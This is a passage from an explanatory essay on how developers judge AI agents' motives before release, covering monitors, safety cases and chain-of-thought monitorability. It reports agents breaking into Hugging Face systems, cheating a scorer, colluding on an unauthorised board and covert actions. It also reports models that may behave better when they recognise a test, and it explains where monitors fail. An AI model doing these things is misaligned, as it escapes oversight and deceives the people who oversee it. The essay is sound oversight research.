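The developer could also test the agent's explanation by looking for the internal state that represents the earlier mistake, suppressing it and running the same task again. If the agent then left the backup alone even though the disk was still full, lack of space would not have been its whole reason.

This is the best check on a single suspicious decision, but someone has to suspect a particular reason before looking for it, and failing to find it may only mean that the search was poor. The check is also too slow to run on a million decisions, so a developer could require it only for those that other checks had flagged.

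In practice, companies use a less demanding method to decide what to review. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system in which probes first search the model's activations for suspicious patterns. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Because a probe reads activations without changing them, an alert is a reason to investigate but doesn't confirm what the model was trying to do.

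### A good record without an explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations from accurate algorithms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it worked. An explanation based on poorly understood causes may be less reliable than a careful trial. London would limit an algorithm to the tasks for which trials have shown it to be accurate.

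For the agent, this would mean running many trials without asking about its motives. Suppose it completes 10,000 trial tasks without a dangerous action. If the true rate of such actions is *p*, the probability of seeing none in 10,000 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But a million tasks could still include 300 dangerous actions. This might be acceptable if each one lost a company an afternoon's work, but not if one of them could shut down a hospital.

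The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, and that the tests before deployment had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that tests should match the range and length of the tasks a model will really do. London's restriction to tested tasks helps here, but it is hard to apply to an agent that can take on almost any task on a computer.

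Medicine also has the advantage that aspirin has the same chemistry inside a clinical trial as outside it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research reports that training against covert actions reduced their rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. A few serious cases remained, and the models may have improved partly because they were more aware of being tested.

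Apollo Research could raise this doubt because the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Their actions alone would not have revealed this. Explanations can therefore help a developer judge how far to trust a test record, even where London would rely on the record alone.

Of the four standards, reliable disclosure of disqualifying reasons comes closest to what a release decision requires. The other three are mainly ways to check whether a system meets it. Well-chosen predictions can expose a false explanation, intervention can confirm that a suspicious explanation is false, and a long record can put an upper bound on the number of failures that none of the explanations revealed.

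### What 1,200 agents wanted

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to infer the motives of real agents. OpenAI had been testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve, and in July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

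The investigators' evidence included the agents' chains of thought and the messages the agents sent one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 took part in the attack.

The agents' behavior had two possible explanations in terms of their reasons. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored their answers worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat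 within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They already had false answers and lacked only a way to pass them off as real, so the sequence of events fits the investigators' explanation better.

The right fix depends on which motive the agents had. If they wanted the solutions, OpenAI could have removed the temptation by storing the solutions somewhere else. But if they wanted to know how the scorer worked, moving the solutions would not have removed that motive. In that case, the fault might lie in giving agents impossible problems, or in training that had rewarded them for satisfying a scorer by any means.

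One of the investigators claimed, in a post archived by The Code, to have reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, including whether the agents knew that their conduct was unwanted and how they thought about deceiving people. An aggregate understanding may not explain what each agent did, just as a historian can often establish why an army marched without knowing why each soldier did. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let the others persuade it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Curiosity about the scorer explains what the group did, but this agent seems to have been going along with the group.

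The records were not fully reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. The three investigators also had far too much text to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying about what it read, but were not confident that they would have caught it. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the models that helped him, though he expects this to change with future models.

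The inquiry therefore supports a moderately confident account of the group's motive during one week. It gives much less support to predictions about what the same models would do elsewhere, which a developer needs to know before releasing them. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier proposed that investigations examine whether an agent would have done something worse under other circumstances, and whether its motive came from a particular part of its training. Outsiders would need to run the models themselves and analyse the training data to answer these questions.

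### Safety cases

In other industries, whoever wants to operate a dangerous system has to show that it is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments for AI, and thinks they should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

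In a safety case for the agent that looks after computers, the developer might claim that the agent cannot delete anything important without permission, that a monitor will notice if it tries, and that it rarely tries. The agent's explanations would support at most the last two claims. If the first claim is well established, the developer can accept more doubt about the agent's motives. This is an advantage over judging explanations alone, but it applies only while the restrictions hold, and the agents at OpenAI were also supposed to be isolated.

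In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which deal only with reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend testing the barriers around a model in training, monitoring it live and pausing the run automatically if something goes wrong. Under the guidelines, developers should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which would have helped the Hugging Face investigators. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits beyond which the work has to stop.

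Another recommendation is to hide a model's chain of thought from the automatic graders that decide its rewards. If graders penalise a model for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to leave the intention out of its reasoning and still act on it. Developers can easily break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that graders could see the chains of thought in part of the training of recent OpenAI models, and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that its error had not made the reasoning less useful.

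Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His most useful suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if something prevented it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. The backup example supports this, because if the agent tried to destroy the record of its mistake and failed only because it lacked permission, the attempt would do no harm, but the developer would learn as much about its motives as from a successful deletion.

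By November the approach had spread beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and one before public release. During research OpenAI relies mainly on barriers and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. After release, the model has more access and its dispositions matter more. Evidence about the model's reasons therefore matters most after release, when mistakes are hardest to undo.

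### Five conditions for monitoring written reasoning

Most monitoring of reasons depends on the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a promising but fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break it down into five conditions, and propose something that developers should disclose for each:

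1. The model writes down its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks. Qualified outsiders should get access to the raw text and the relevant details of the model's design.
2. People can read the reasoning. A grader should rate it from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow.
3. The text reflects the computation the model performed. Developers should publish results from several tests of faithfulness, because no single test detects every kind of failure.
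4. A monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers should report the share of harmful actions that escape it.
5. Reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone. Developers should report the difference.

The conditions form a chain, so moderate weaknesses add up. Suppose that the reasoning behind a dangerous decision appears in the text 95% of the time, that people can read it in 95% of those cases, that it names the dangerous reason in 80% of the readable ones, and that the monitor reacts to 90% of the reasons it names. The monitor will then catch

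0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 65%

of the dangerous decisions, or 13 out of 20. If a monitor that sees only the actions would catch 12, the reasoning has added little by itself, although the two monitors together may catch more because they miss different decisions.

Davies and Bearman chose their disclosures from 21 candidates, scored on criteria such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. They acknowledge that the scores are partly a matter of judgment. They then compared their list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies fully disclosed how much the reasoning adds to monitoring, but only part of what the other four conditions call for. They also define and measure these qualities differently, so an outsider cannot tell whose model is easier to monitor. OpenAI has published data and code for its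 tests to encourage a common method, though some tests rely on private or restricted data.

The published results are discouraging. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document released with the model in September, OpenAI reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than those of earlier models. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and was much better at controlling what its reasoning looked like. A model would probably need this last ability to mislead a monitor on purpose, though having it does not make the model's reasoning false. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still considered its reasoning legible and informative.

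OpenAI released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough. This is the main weakness of their proposal, because a developer could disclose everything on the list while its model failed every condition. OpenAI has since suggested something stronger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability limit, and it would make monitorability the central criterion for the first such limit. It left open who would enforce this.

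The effect of such a rule would depend on which number it used. If regulators required explanations to be faithful 95% of the time, the first agent in the invented trial would pass and the second would fail. A rule based on the share of dangerous decisions that escape detection would rank the two agents correctly. But someone outside the company would have to look for those decisions, because a developer that searched less thoroughly would find fewer and report a better result.
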